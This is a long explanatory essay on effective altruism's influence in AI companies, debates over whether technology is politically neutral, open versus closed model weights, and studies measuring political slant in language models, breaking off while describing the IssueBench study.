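# The political beliefs of AI developers and the role of effective altruism in AI companies

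## What is effective altruism, and what are the rival views of AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun in Oxford around 2009, that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with money and time. It grew out of charity for the world's poorest people. Many of its members now believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and some have founded, funded or joined the companies that build it. Other people in and around those companies think this fear is mistaken, that it distracts from harms AI is already causing, or that it will make the United States lose its lead over China. In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked EA for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026).

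### From a drowning child to three causes

The argument behind effective altruism predates the movement. In late 1971, after poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) about what people in richer countries owed them. Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He then adds the principle that anyone who can prevent something bad, without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes don't matter next to the child's life.

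Singer's principle makes no exception for distance, so a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as the child in the pond. It also applies however many other people could help. Singer considers the objection that nobody owes more than £5, because the relief fund would have enough money if everybody gave that much. That would follow if everybody did give £5, but they don't, so each person who can give more ought to. Giving to famine relief is then a duty rather than a kindness, and buying new clothes merely to look well dressed is wrong. Singer knew this was far from ordinary morality and thought ordinary morality should change.

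Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either reject the principle or find a difference between the pond and the famine. One possible difference is knowledge, since the passer-by can see that wading in will work. Singer grants that people may judge better how to help a neighbour, but answers that expert observers from relief organisations can direct aid abroad almost as well. In 1972 a donor had little means of checking this factual claim about charities.

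Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld belonged to a group of eight friends in finance who researched charities in their spare time. The group asked private foundations to share what they had learned, but the foundations refused. In 2007, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*, the two quit their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell, which publishes analyses of how much good charities do per dollar. Earlier evaluators had looked mostly at overheads and executive pay, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman told the news agency AFP for an explainer in The Standard. GiveWell's top charities hand out bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A, and pay families to vaccinate their babies. By GiveWell's own estimate, this work has saved about 340,000 lives. Olvera (2026) puts that figure first in her defence of the movement, *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*.

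In Oxford, meanwhile, the philosopher Toby Ord, inspired by Singer's ideas, decided to give away a large part of his income. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and the philosopher William MacAskill. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. In the first year 64 people joined, according to Giving What We Can, and it now has 11,207 lifetime pledgers. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours followed in 2011 and moved the Oxford group's attention "away from just charity", as MacAskill recalls in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*. Late that year the two organisations needed a name for an umbrella body and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave the movement its name. Early on, the movement steered talented graduates towards well-paid jobs in finance so that they could give the money away.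 The best known of them was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, which badly damaged the movement.

Effective altruism (EA) aims to do the most good, which raises the question of what it would permit. In a 2015 debate, someone asked MacAskill whether he would rescue a child from a burning building or a Picasso that he could sell for charity, and he chose the Picasso. *Effective altruism*, a 2020 encyclopedia entry by MacAskill and Pummer, defines EA more cautiously as using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and trying to do it, "without violating any side‐constraints". A side-constraint is a moral limit that holds even when breaking it would bring a better result. People in the movement need not accept that wording, since the term has no official definition, according to the abstract of MacAskill's *The definition of effective altruism*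 (2019).

The largest sums came through GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The partnership was named Open Philanthropy in 2014, became an independent organisation in June 2017, and was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving keep separate staff and money, but Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient Giving's, according to a GiveWell (2017) page updated in December 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the grantmaker as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history, and explains the new name as a way to signal that it now serves many donors. Good Ventures still provides most of the money. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures had given more than $4 billion with the grantmaker's help,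 while other donors supplied a little over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

Coefficient Giving chooses a cause before it chooses a charity, using a method typical of EA. It scores each cause for importance (how many suffer, and how badly), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money would help). Lead poisoning scored well on all three. It kills around a million people a year, philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it, and blood lead levels in Bangladesh fell by roughly 30% after regulators acted on contaminated turmeric.

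This kind of reasoning has produced three main causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. The philosopher Richard Chappell, a proponent of EA, described the last to AFP as the most controversial. The argument for helping animals is much like Singer's. Many effective altruists argue that if suffering matters wherever it happens, it also matters in any species, and farms hold billions of animals.

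### How AI moved to the front

Longtermism extends the same impartiality to time. It is the view that the welfare of people who may live far in the future, of whom there could be a great many, should weigh heavily in what we do now. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that each delay in developing technology might prevent an astronomical number of happy lives, because it postpones the settlement of space. By the same reasoning, extinction is far worse than delay, because it would prevent all of those lives. Longtermists therefore came to put existential risk first, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

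Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives, and a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. In expectation, the project saves a million lives, about three times GiveWell's estimate for all its work. But nobody could tell afterwards whether it had lowered the chance by that much or not at all. The Economist, in a leader that the Hindustan Times ran as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, objected that nobody can weigh quantities so large and uncertain, and that extinction is so dire that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the needs of people alive today.

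A subtler objection comes from inside the field. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that, across a range of assumptions, people who think the risk of extinction is high should place less value on reducing it. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, forever, it can expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to five. The gain is only one century, far short of trillions of lives, because the 20% risk returns in the next century. Longtermists therefore also need to assume that the danger is temporary and that humanity will be much safer if it gets through the present period. Whether this is true is an empirical question that is hard to settle.

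Longtermism alone does not explain EA's attention to AI, since engineered pandemics and nuclear war also threaten the future. That attention owes much to the rationalist community, an online movement around the forum LessWrong that has long warned about superintelligent AI. Its central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded LessWrong in 2009 and has argued since the 2000s that such a system could wipe out humanity. Rationalists try to reason with explicit probabilities and correct for known biases. The two communities shared members and habits of thought, and AI looked like an excellent cause by EA's criteria because the stakes were enormous and hardly anyone was working on it. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, began funding AI safety research in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release.

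The movement's results became harder to measure in the process. A charity that hands out bednets can count deaths from malaria. Where the aim is to make a catastrophe less likely, Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less illuminating, and it relies on judgement and ranking instead. Its example is bioterrorism, but AI catastrophe presents the same difficulty. Effective altruists can fairly defend their judgement on AI by pointing out that they repeatedly foresaw how fast the technology would advance, a record that the Economist leader, though critical, calls impressive. But accurate forecasts of the speed of progress do not show that the worst outcome is likely.

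AI also gets a smaller share of effective altruists' money than of the press coverage. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis now but that global health has received much more money for many years, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Robinson has an obvious reason to stress this, but the pledgers' donations for 2025 point the same way. Of that money, 48% went to global health and wellbeing, 14% to reducing catastrophic risks of all kinds and 12% to animal welfare, according to Giving What We Can's *We’re a global community giving part of our income*. Those figures leave out the big foundations. Olvera adds that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone.

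### The companies

Five American companies come up often in these arguments. Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in 2015, partly because they feared what AI might do in the wrong hands. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, builds its own models, as does xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 to make the chatbot Grok.

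The Economist leader credits effective altruists with helping to start both OpenAI and Anthropic, in the belief that people who understood the dangers should control the technology. It adds that they have probably sped up AI by creating more competitors. However, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk never joined the movement, though he spoke at an EA conference in 2015, and Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei says he is not part of it.

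### The rival camps

Effective altruists who work on AI mostly want developers to slow down, governments to regulate the technology, and safety research to be funded. Leading figures among them accept that AI may be hugely beneficial. Three other groups have different goals.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible and opposes most limits on it. The name, a play on "effective altruism", first appeared in a 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous writers. One of them, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon argues that life exists to use ever more energy and that civilisation will do this through AI. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their online profiles, probably more because of its policy than its physics. Accelerationists generally think the risk of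 extinction is negligible, and say that even if it were not, many AI systems competing in a free market would contain it better than a regulator. The broader group of techno-optimists holds that technology does, or will, bring far more good than harm. Their best-known text is Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are trying to win the public over with a more optimistic message about AI's benefits.

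AI ethics researchers put present harms first, such as biased decisions about jobs or policing, the mistreatment of workers, environmental damage, and the concentration of power in a few firms. Many of them come from the study of algorithmic bias or the social study of science. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and one of the most prominent, coined the label TESCREAL with the philosopher Émile Torres for EA and six related movements. Ethics researchers want developers to answer for the systems they have already released, and they object when money and official attention go to extinction risk instead. The split became public in March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed, and several ethics researchers condemned the letter as a diversion. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas,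 2024) traces much of the disagreement to whether people will eventually be able to build AI agents beyond anyone's control. Safety researchers think they will, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two sides also differ in values, with the safety side counting total welfare and the ethics side giving priority to people who are already badly off. Bristow and colleagues also warn that the two camps are partly caricatures. Both distrust the companies and support many of the same regulations.

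National-competition hawks judge AI policy by whether it helps the United States beat China. They want data centres built quickly, few restrictions on American developers, and AI used by the armed forces. President Trump holds this view. He has dismissed the danger of AI as a sham and says that a conspiracy against data centres benefits only China. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts, is also a hawk. In September 2026 he compared concern with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, as ABC Color reported. He argued that revolutionaries once claimed special knowledge of where history was going, that safety advocates now claim special knowledge of its probabilities, and that both groups conclude that an enlightened few must restrain everyone else. Hawks are in as much of a hurry as accelerationists, but they distrust government much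 less because they see AI as a contest between states.

### Two senses of "ideology"

Members of these camps accuse one another of ideology, but they do not always mean the same thing by the word. In the everyday sense, an ideology is a set of political beliefs that guides action. In the critical sense, which goes back to Marx, it is a set of beliefs that serves and hides the interests of those who hold it.

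The belief that AI could destroy humanity, and that careful people should therefore be the ones to build it, is ideological in the everyday sense if it leads people to choose a career, give money or lobby for a law. Evidence of this is fairly easy to find, and it is strongest when people give something up to act on the belief. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left a job at Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His fear of AI led him away from the idea that careful people should build it.

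The same belief is ideological in the critical sense if it persists because it benefits those who hold it. It advertises the power of a company's product, can justify rules that a rich company can afford and a small rival cannot, and lets people who are growing very wealthy see their wealth as a by-product of public service. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* makes a charge of this kind against EA as a whole, describing it as close to a "moral permission structure" for the rich, though it exempts many individual members. Showing that a belief is ideological in this sense takes more evidence, because a company can gain from a belief without the gain being the reason for it. Its founders may have held the belief for years before there was any money in it. A critic would have to find cases where the belief conflicted with the company's interest and see which one the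 company followed.

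## Can a technology be politically neutral?

Critics who call AI companies ideological are usually talking about the beliefs of the people who run them. A company can answer that its founders' beliefs don't matter, because its product is only a tool and becomes political only when somebody uses it. Philosophers debated this argument decades before ChatGPT, using guns, bridges and farm machinery as examples.

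### The case for neutrality

The neutrality thesis is the claim that technologies carry no values of their own and only their uses can be good or bad. The same knife can peel an orange for a starving person or kill an innocent one. The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the thesis its most thorough defence in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). According to the philosopher Boaz Miller, a critic of Pitt, most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, but it remains common among engineers and the general public (*Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, 2021).

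As Miller reconstructs the argument, Pitt starts from the premise that if a device contains values in any interesting sense, people must be able to observe them there. Pitt then argues that nobody can. The plans of a road bridge give the clearance under the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one number a political value and the other just a measurement. In the finished bridge, people can observe only bricks and stone. For Pitt, a value is a preferred state of affairs that a person or group endorses and that moves them to act, so it makes sense to look for values in people.

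Pitt also asks whose values a device would contain. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a source of prestige, the players as a step towards a professional career, and the students as everything they like about the place. Nothing in the stadium's physical structure makes one of these values more a part of it than the others.

Pitt grants that engineers make value judgements. Suppose they can cast a concrete ceiling by a cheaper method and must decide how much evidence of its safety is enough. If they demand a lot, they put safety ahead of cost, and the ceiling reflects that choice. But all human decisions involve such weighing, so in Pitt's view, calling technology "value-laden" only repeats the truism that people decide according to their values. He also worries that people who blame the machine excuse whoever chose to use it.

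The neutrality thesis allows that technologies can have very large effects. *On Guns and other Devices* observes that a society in which guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly. Pitt can accept this, because he denies only that the difference comes from a value in the gun itself.

### Bridges, tomatoes and bombs

The best-known case against neutrality is much older than Pitt's defence of it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, so a factory or a beach can have politics as much as a parliament can. Winner makes two arguments, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

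One way a technology can be political is that people can settle a dispute by designing it in a particular way. Winner's famous example is Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. Some of the roughly two hundred overpasses on Long Island's parkways had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses built them low on purpose to keep buses off the parkways, which would make it harder for the poor and black New Yorkers who depended on buses to reach Jones Beach, Moses's prized public park.

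In another of Winner's cases, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 in the 1880s on new moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he gave them up after three years. By then he had used them to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union.

A defender of neutrality can accept both stories, because a powerful man's purposes explain the political effects in each. The tomato harvester is harder to explain this way. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and, in later models, sorts it electronically. Breeders produced a tougher, less tasty tomato that could survive the handling. The machine saved five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so only very large farms could justify buying it. The number of tomato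 growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

Nobody seems to have planned for the tomato harvester to concentrate the industry, and Winner cites two researchers who expressly say its inventors did not intend this. In Winner's account, agricultural research at public universities had favoured big agribusiness for decades, and the harvester was one more result of that pattern. Designers of buses and buildings similarly shut out disabled people because they never thought about them. Winner adds that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. Changing course becomes hard once they have invested money and equipment in it and formed habits around it, which is why he compares technical innovations to laws.

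Winner also argues that some technologies require, or at least favour, a certain kind of authority, however people design them. Friedrich Engels made a similar argument to the anarchists in 1872, when he wrote that workers who took over a cotton mill after the revolution would still have to fit their hours to the running of the steam engine. Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb. Any state that has one, democratic or not, must keep it under a rigid chain of command so that its handling is predictable.

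Winner distinguishes between stronger and weaker claims of this kind. A technology may require a political arrangement as a practical necessity, or it may only be strongly compatible with one, as advocates of solar power say it is with local democracy. The arrangement may also stay inside the technical system or spread to the society around it. The atomic bomb requires hierarchy among the people who handle it but does not turn the whole country into a dictatorship. Winner thinks, however, that democracies have to work to keep habits of hierarchy from spreading.

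Winner was more worried about plutonium. If power stations recycled it as fuel, terrorists might steal some, and that risk would give governments a strong case for background checks, informers and wiretapping, for ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers. Governments would not be physically forced to take these measures, but Winner expected that once the plutonium existed, people who objected would seem unrealistic.

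### What is left of the bridges

Nearly twenty years later, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found little support for the story about Moses. Caro's account of the motive rests on two interviews, with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who spoke almost half a century after the event. Joerges could find no earlier source. Parkways across the United States also barred buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles, with a single apparent exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to, so he had no reason to pay for taller bridges. Ordinary roads also led to the coast. Moses wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent one-way fare was sending low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island instead.

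These points mostly weaken the claim that the bridges kept black New Yorkers off the beach, since the bus ban and the cost of the trip would have had much the same effect whatever the height of the bridges. They have less bearing on what Moses wanted. Shapiro's testimony is late and thin, but he was there. The ban does not contradict him, because a ban is much easier to reverse than the height of two hundred bridges. Joerges himself calls Moses an undemocratic scoundrel. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), his reply to critics, he said he had not set out to disprove Winner's account, which is surprising because his own abstract calls the story counterfactual.

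The rest of Winner's argument does not rely on the bridges. His harvester example depends on prices and farm sizes, not on anyone's motives, and Joerges acknowledges in a footnote that Winner had discussed outcomes nobody intended. He complains that scholars ignored those passages and kept retelling the bridge story, which has a villain, and adding errors to it.

Joerges has a deeper disagreement with Winner. He thinks a building's power comes from the rules about who may use it and that its physical form seldom adds much. This fairly describes the parkways, where the exclusion already came from a regulation. It fits the harvester less well, because no regulation stopped small growers from buying one. The machine's size and price were enough to exclude them, although a cooperative of small farms might have shared one and changed the outcome. Winner could probably accept that possibility,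 since he holds that the effects of a flexible technology depend on who gets to choose how to build and arrange it.

### Can anyone find the values?

Miller replies to Pitt that an artefact can embody a value that people don't see. City councils fit benches with high bars between the seats so that homeless people cannot sleep on them, and most passers-by never notice. Miller argues that people can often find such values by asking why a feature exists. His principle is that an artefact embodies a value if a value-laden function needs certain physical features and those features have no other reasonable justification. His gravest example is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, whose design cannot be explained without mentioning mass murder. Unlike ordinary crematoria, they had extra chambers for speed, no ornament and no provision for keeping one person's ashes apart from another's.

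In discussing the stadium, Miller compares values to money. A five-dollar bill is money because people in general treat it as money, and it stays money even if one person refuses to. Likewise, a cross in a church has a religious meaning even if a visitor reads it differently.

Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that objects last, so the decisions built into them still affect people after the decision-makers have gone. People can change their minds about disability, but the New York subway still has its staircases and narrow platforms, and rebuilding it would mean digging up much of the city. Miller also turns Pitt's moral worry around by noting that arms dealers use the neutrality thesis to escape blame for what their weapons do. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, admitted that he had exploited technicians who thought their work had no moral content.

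Miller assumes for the sake of argument that the bridge story is true, but its truth matters more than he lets on. Joerges argued that the bridges were built low to save money and to fit each one into its landscape. If he is right, then by Miller's own principle nobody can infer racism from the bridges. A device that fails the test might still embody a value, because Miller offers the principle only as a sufficient condition. But companies make most products for several reasons, so the test will be conclusive mainly in extreme cases like the furnaces.

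People often cite the historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law: "Technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral." Kranzberg explained in 1986 that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their purpose, and that the same technology can have different results in different circumstances. In *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018), the historian Eric Schatzberg finds little in this explanation beyond the familiar idea of unintended consequences. He prefers to read the law as a claim that technology is a form of human action and so always carries human values, good and evil. Pitt could accept either reading, since he never denied that technologies have consequences and he thinks values belong in human action.

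### Three claims and one decision about AI

People who say that technology is not neutral may mean that it has political effects, that its design embodies values, or that it dictates a political order. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

A model's weights are the numbers that a developer sets by training it, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can publish the weights so that other people can download, run and alter the model, or keep them on its own servers and sell access through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a spectrum between these two options. It lists Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as models with downloadable weights, and Anthropic's Claude 4 as one that users reach through an API. Most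 models with published weights are "open-weight" rather than fully open source, because their developers withhold the training data and code.

Publishing weights has political effects, in Winner's sense of changing who holds power. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads, and American developers as a whole for more than 60%. Then the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, gave online communities a model they could adapt instead of training one from scratch. Of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, American developers accounted for 15.8%, Chinese developers for 17.1% and people with no affiliation for 33.8%.

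Those figures cover only open models, not closed services. There is some evidence that open and closed models compete. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on one marketplace where their shares moved with their relative prices and abilities. Kranzberg's remark about circumstances also applies to publishing weights, which spreads American influence when Meta does it and Chinese influence when DeepSeek does.

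It is harder to say whether the choice to publish or withhold a model's weights embodies values, and Pitt's challenge has some force. The weights and any political slant in the model's answers are the same either way. The choice changes what surrounds the weights, such as user accounts, prices, usage logs, filters and the developer's power to withdraw the model.

OpenAI offered its GPT-3 model only through an API, saying that this let it respond to misuse, whereas it would be hard to adjust access after releasing the weights. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists the decision's commercial benefits to OpenAI, including the ability to set prices, collect usage data and make other businesses depend on it. Since safety and commercial interest were both reasons to restrict access, the episode can't show which of them decided it. Miller's principle doesn't settle this either, because every restriction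 on the service has both a reasonable safety justification and a reasonable commercial one.

His argument about durability works better, and it applies mainly to published weights. A company that runs a service can change the terms later, but it can't recall weights it has published, and users can strip out their safety training. If the company later decides that the benefits didn't outweigh the risks, it can't undo its decision to publish.

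Publishing a model's weights also favours certain values. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, found that they value working offline, keeping sensitive data at home and avoiding silent updates that change how a model behaves. Published weights give users that independence as reliably as an API gives its operator control. Even a developer with mixed or muddled motives may be unable to find a design that favours neither side. This conclusion is weaker than the one drawn from Miller's furnaces, but it makes "we only build the tool" a poor answer to questions about release.

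The claim that AI dictates a political order is the weakest. Some supporters of open models expect openness to decentralise AI by itself. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, disputes this. Using published weights depends on a few maintainers, volunteers and well-placed firms, who convert them into usable formats, host them and keep the software working. The study suggests, among other things, that developers of large open models should have to supply tested code for at least one alternative to CUDA, the software platform for Nvidia's chips, a rule that would be unnecessary if openness decentralised AI automatically.

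Longpre and colleagues also see a possible new concentration around DeepSeek and Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's models. Anyone who has the weights of the largest models still needs a data centre to run them. In Winner's terms, open weights are compatible with dispersed power but do not require it. AI does not require developers to close their models either, since OpenAI and Google both sell closed models and publish the weights of others.

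This could change if a model, like Winner's plutonium, could help someone cause a catastrophe. Because released weights cannot be recalled, there would then be a strong reason to keep them under guard, and AI would be more like the bomb than the harvester. Safety advocates think developers are approaching such models or already have them, and accelerationists generally disagree. The dispute is factual, and mainly about how much a model adds to what a malicious person can already do. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the American agency that reviewed the question, supported open models and recommended collecting evidence in case the government later had to intervene.

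Even if a model were as dangerous as plutonium, someone would have to guard its weights, but the people who write the rules would still choose whether the guard was a company, a government or an international body. Winner's fear about surveillance would also apply, because the guard would have a strong reason to watch its staff and customers.

### What machine-learning researchers say they value

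Researchers decide what counts as a good model long before a company decides whether to release it. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues set out to show that these decisions are not neutral in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021). They took the 100 most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and marked every sentence that presented a property of the work as desirable. They started with a list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them. They marked more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

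Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent did not mention any social need the work might meet, and only 4% argued rigorously for a link between the work and such a need. One paper mentioned possible harms, another discussed them, and the other 98 did neither. Over the same decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55%, and the share with an author from a big technology firm from 13% to 47%.

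The counts are fairly reliable. Pairs of annotators double-checked 40% of the papers and agreed 87% of the time about individual sentences. They agreed only moderately about which values a whole paper expressed, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the most common values appeared so often that other readers would probably find the same ones. The sample is deliberately narrow, and it ends in 2019, before the present industry.

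Birhane and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that researchers define these values in ways that concentrate power. Their best example is efficiency. Among the papers that valued it, only 15% emphasized using few resources. Most of the rest emphasized training bigger models on more data, which helps whoever already has the most computers. But this is an interpretation of what authors wrote, and a method invented for scaling up can also help people with few resources. Longpre and colleagues found a fivefold rise in the use of quantization, a technique that compresses models to run on smaller machines. Hobbyists and small groups online now do much of this compression. As with the harvester, the inventors' stated aims are a poor guide to who benefits.

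*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) later covered far more papers in far less depth. Jiang's team wrote a codebook of ten values, labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and used those sentences to build word-list classifiers, which they ran on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer-vision researchers stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, much as Birhane's team would have predicted, while researchers in computer architecture and operating systems stressed efficiency and performance. Researchers in interdisciplinary fields, including human–computer interaction and the ethics of computing, mentioned openness more often. In AI-related fields, seven of the ten values appeared more often over the decade, which Jiang's team take to mean that researchers now state their values more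 clearly.

The two teams disagree about method. Birhane and colleagues tried keyword searches and simple classifiers but rejected them because they missed new values and overcounted easily spotted ones. Jiang and colleagues found that their word lists matched human labels reasonably well, with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) between 0.71 and 0.88. But a classifier with ten fixed categories cannot identify values outside them, and authors rarely discuss in an abstract who might lose from their work. Jiang and colleagues also left funding for later research, so nobody has yet repeated the corporate part of the earlier study on this scale.

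## Do developers' politics show up in their AI systems?

A chatbot is easier to test for political values than a bridge, because it will write about politics on request and researchers can compare the products of different makers. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of existing text. If models slant in different directions, each towards its maker's views, that is evidence against the thesis that technology is neutral. Researchers rarely know what a company's staff believe, so most studies use the company's home country as a stand-in.

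### Rating four thousand political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from companies in the United States, China, Russia, Europe, Israel and the Gulf. They inferred each model's views from how it described 3,991 politically relevant people of roughly the past century, rather than asking for its opinions. They first gave the model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral. They ran the test in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported, and checked the descriptions against Wikipedia in case a model had confused one person with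 another.

The team also tagged each person as for or against ideas such as the European Union, using 61 tags adapted from a scheme for coding party manifestos. They then averaged each model's ratings for each tag to create its political profile in each language. These profiles differed most along a dimension from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation.

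The models' answers varied with the language of the request. In Chinese, they rated critics of China lower, and in Russian they were more critical of the West. In English, French and Spanish, they gave similar results, with higher ratings for people associated with human rights, equality and the environment.

The maker's region mattered too, and models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. The differences were largest when Buyl and colleagues compared models by both maker and language. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably, while Chinese models writing in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably, with some exceptions.

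Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini gave higher ratings to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok gave higher ratings to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Meta's models resembled Google's, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's resembled xAI's. The similarity between Anthropic's and xAI's models is evidence against the idea that a founder's politics set a model's slant, since xAI's founder, Elon Musk, campaigned for Trump in 2024 and Anthropic's founders did not.

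The study's design does not fully support the claim in its title. Because each model graded its own descriptions, some of the gap between two models may come from how they grade. The team also compared each group with the average of all groups, which shows how the groups differ from one another but not which is furthest from a neutral point. Buyl and colleagues did not want to define such a point. They also did not try to find the causes of the differences, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

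### Do the results depend on the wording?

Buyl and colleagues avoided direct questions because earlier studies that used them got unstable answers. Those studies usually used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers to each statement, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that had given this test to language models, ten of which had forced the models to pick an answer.

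When they were not forced to choose an answer, three of the four GPT models that Röttger's team tested gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant model avoided about a quarter of the questions. When the researchers forced an answer, small changes in wording moved the result. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than how it "perceives" a statement, shifted its position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements across ten versions of the question. When the team let it write freely, it argued against 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format.

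These results undermine exact scores more than claims about political direction, because both models tested with reworded questions stayed in the test's "libertarian left" quarter under every wording. People's answers also change with the wording of a question, though much less. Röttger and colleagues recommended testing models on tasks that people actually give them and limiting conclusions to those tasks.

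Much of the same team then did this in *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). They took 212 political issues and 3,916 ways of asking for help with writing from real conversations between people and chatbots. They combined these, framing each issue neutrally, positively or negatively, to make 2.49 million prompts. They ran about a quarter of the prompts on eight models, with five answers to each, and used one of the eight, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to sort the answers from wholly favourable to wholly unfavourable.

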